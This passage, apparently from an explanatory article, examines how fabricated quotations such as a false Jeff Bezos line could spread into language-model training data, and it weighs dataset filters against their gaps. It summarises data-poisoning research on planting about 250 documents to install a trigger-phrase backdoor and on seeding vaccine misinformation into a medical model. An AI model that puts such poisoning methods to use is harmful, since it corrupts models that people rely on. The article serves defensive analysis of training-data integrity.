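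Models are much more likely to learn the Bezos quotation from training data. Joshi found thousands of social media posts repeating it, in addition to the news articles. Models already repeat older misattributions that became common in the same way. But the training data will also contain the fact-checks. None of the tests described here shows whether a model trained since June repeats the quotation when it can't search.

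#### How few copies are enough?

Studies in which researchers planted documents in training data suggest that a small number can change a model's behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish whenever they saw a trigger phrase. About 250 planted documents were enough for every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), even though the largest model had learned from over 20 times as much text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack wasn't reliable.

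The experiment doesn't show that models will learn a popular false quotation, even though such a quotation easily exceeds 250 copies. The trigger phrase was unusual, so no genuine text taught the model a different response to it, whereas a question about Bezos and AI resembles thousands of genuine articles. Gibberish is also easier to learn than the exact wording of three sentences. And the attackers' documents all taught the same thing, while pages about a false quotation paraphrase, translate, argue about or debunk it.

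*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies something closer to ordinary misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of a model's training text with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation increased its harmful output by 4.8%. But those articles pushed the model toward a set of false claims, and the study didn't test whether the model would reproduce a particular sentence or attribute one to a particular person.

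Both experiments show what a determined attacker could do, so they give only a rough idea of the danger from an accidental false quotation. That danger should be greatest when the quotation has been copied word for word many times, few fact-checks of it exist, and little else has been written about the supposed speaker. The last condition applies more to an AI safety researcher with a modest public profile than to Bezos.

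### What editors and dataset builders can do

Encyclopedia editors can best guard against fabrications by opening the source of every new quotation and citation, but no one can do that for all the text that comes in. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, is developing a tool called Paste Check, and a volunteer has built an AI source verifier, according to IBTimes UK. People who assemble training data work with far more text and have to rely mostly on automatic filters.

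| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Paste Check | Text pasted directly from some chatbots | Other chatbots' output, and probably text that someone retypes |
| AI source verifier | Clear mismatches between a claim and its source | Sources it can't open, and its own mistakes |
| Fast deletion | Whole articles with obvious signs of AI | One false quotation in an otherwise sound article |
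| Excluding AI encyclopedias from training data | Articles on the original sites | Unlabeled copies elsewhere |
| Removing duplicate pages | Word-for-word copies | Paraphrases and translations |
| Using only text from before ChatGPT | Nearly all chatbot output | Old human misattributions |
| Removing references that no index lists | Many fabricated citations | Fabrications with citation-only entries |

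Some of these measures also remove good material. A dataset that stops in November 2022 would leave out most of the public debate about AI risk, including all of Hinton's warnings since he left Google. With fewer real statements in its training data, a model might fabricate more. Removing every reference that isn't in a scholarly index would also remove references to many real policy reports and blog posts.

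Chatbot makers can also help keep AI-written text out of Wikipedia. Lebleu has come across cases of Claude declining to write a Wikipedia article because doing so would violate the site's policies. Such refusals may deter newcomers, who submit most of the AI-written text that editors identify, but anyone can switch to a model without the restriction.

If the builders of a training dataset delete every page that contains a known false quotation, they could do more harm than good. *No, Jeff Bezos did not say water should be prioritised for AI* (Atkinson, 2026) quotes the false Bezos line, as do articles by Lead Stories and other fact-checkers. A filter that looked only for the words would delete those articles and keep the one from IBTimes UK, which presents the same invention as fact without quoting it. The dataset would then contain the false claim but fewer of the corrections. It would be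 better to delete only the pages that present the line as genuine, but there are too many pages to sort by hand. Another language model would have to do it, and it could mistake a fabrication for a quotation that lacks context, as Gemini did.
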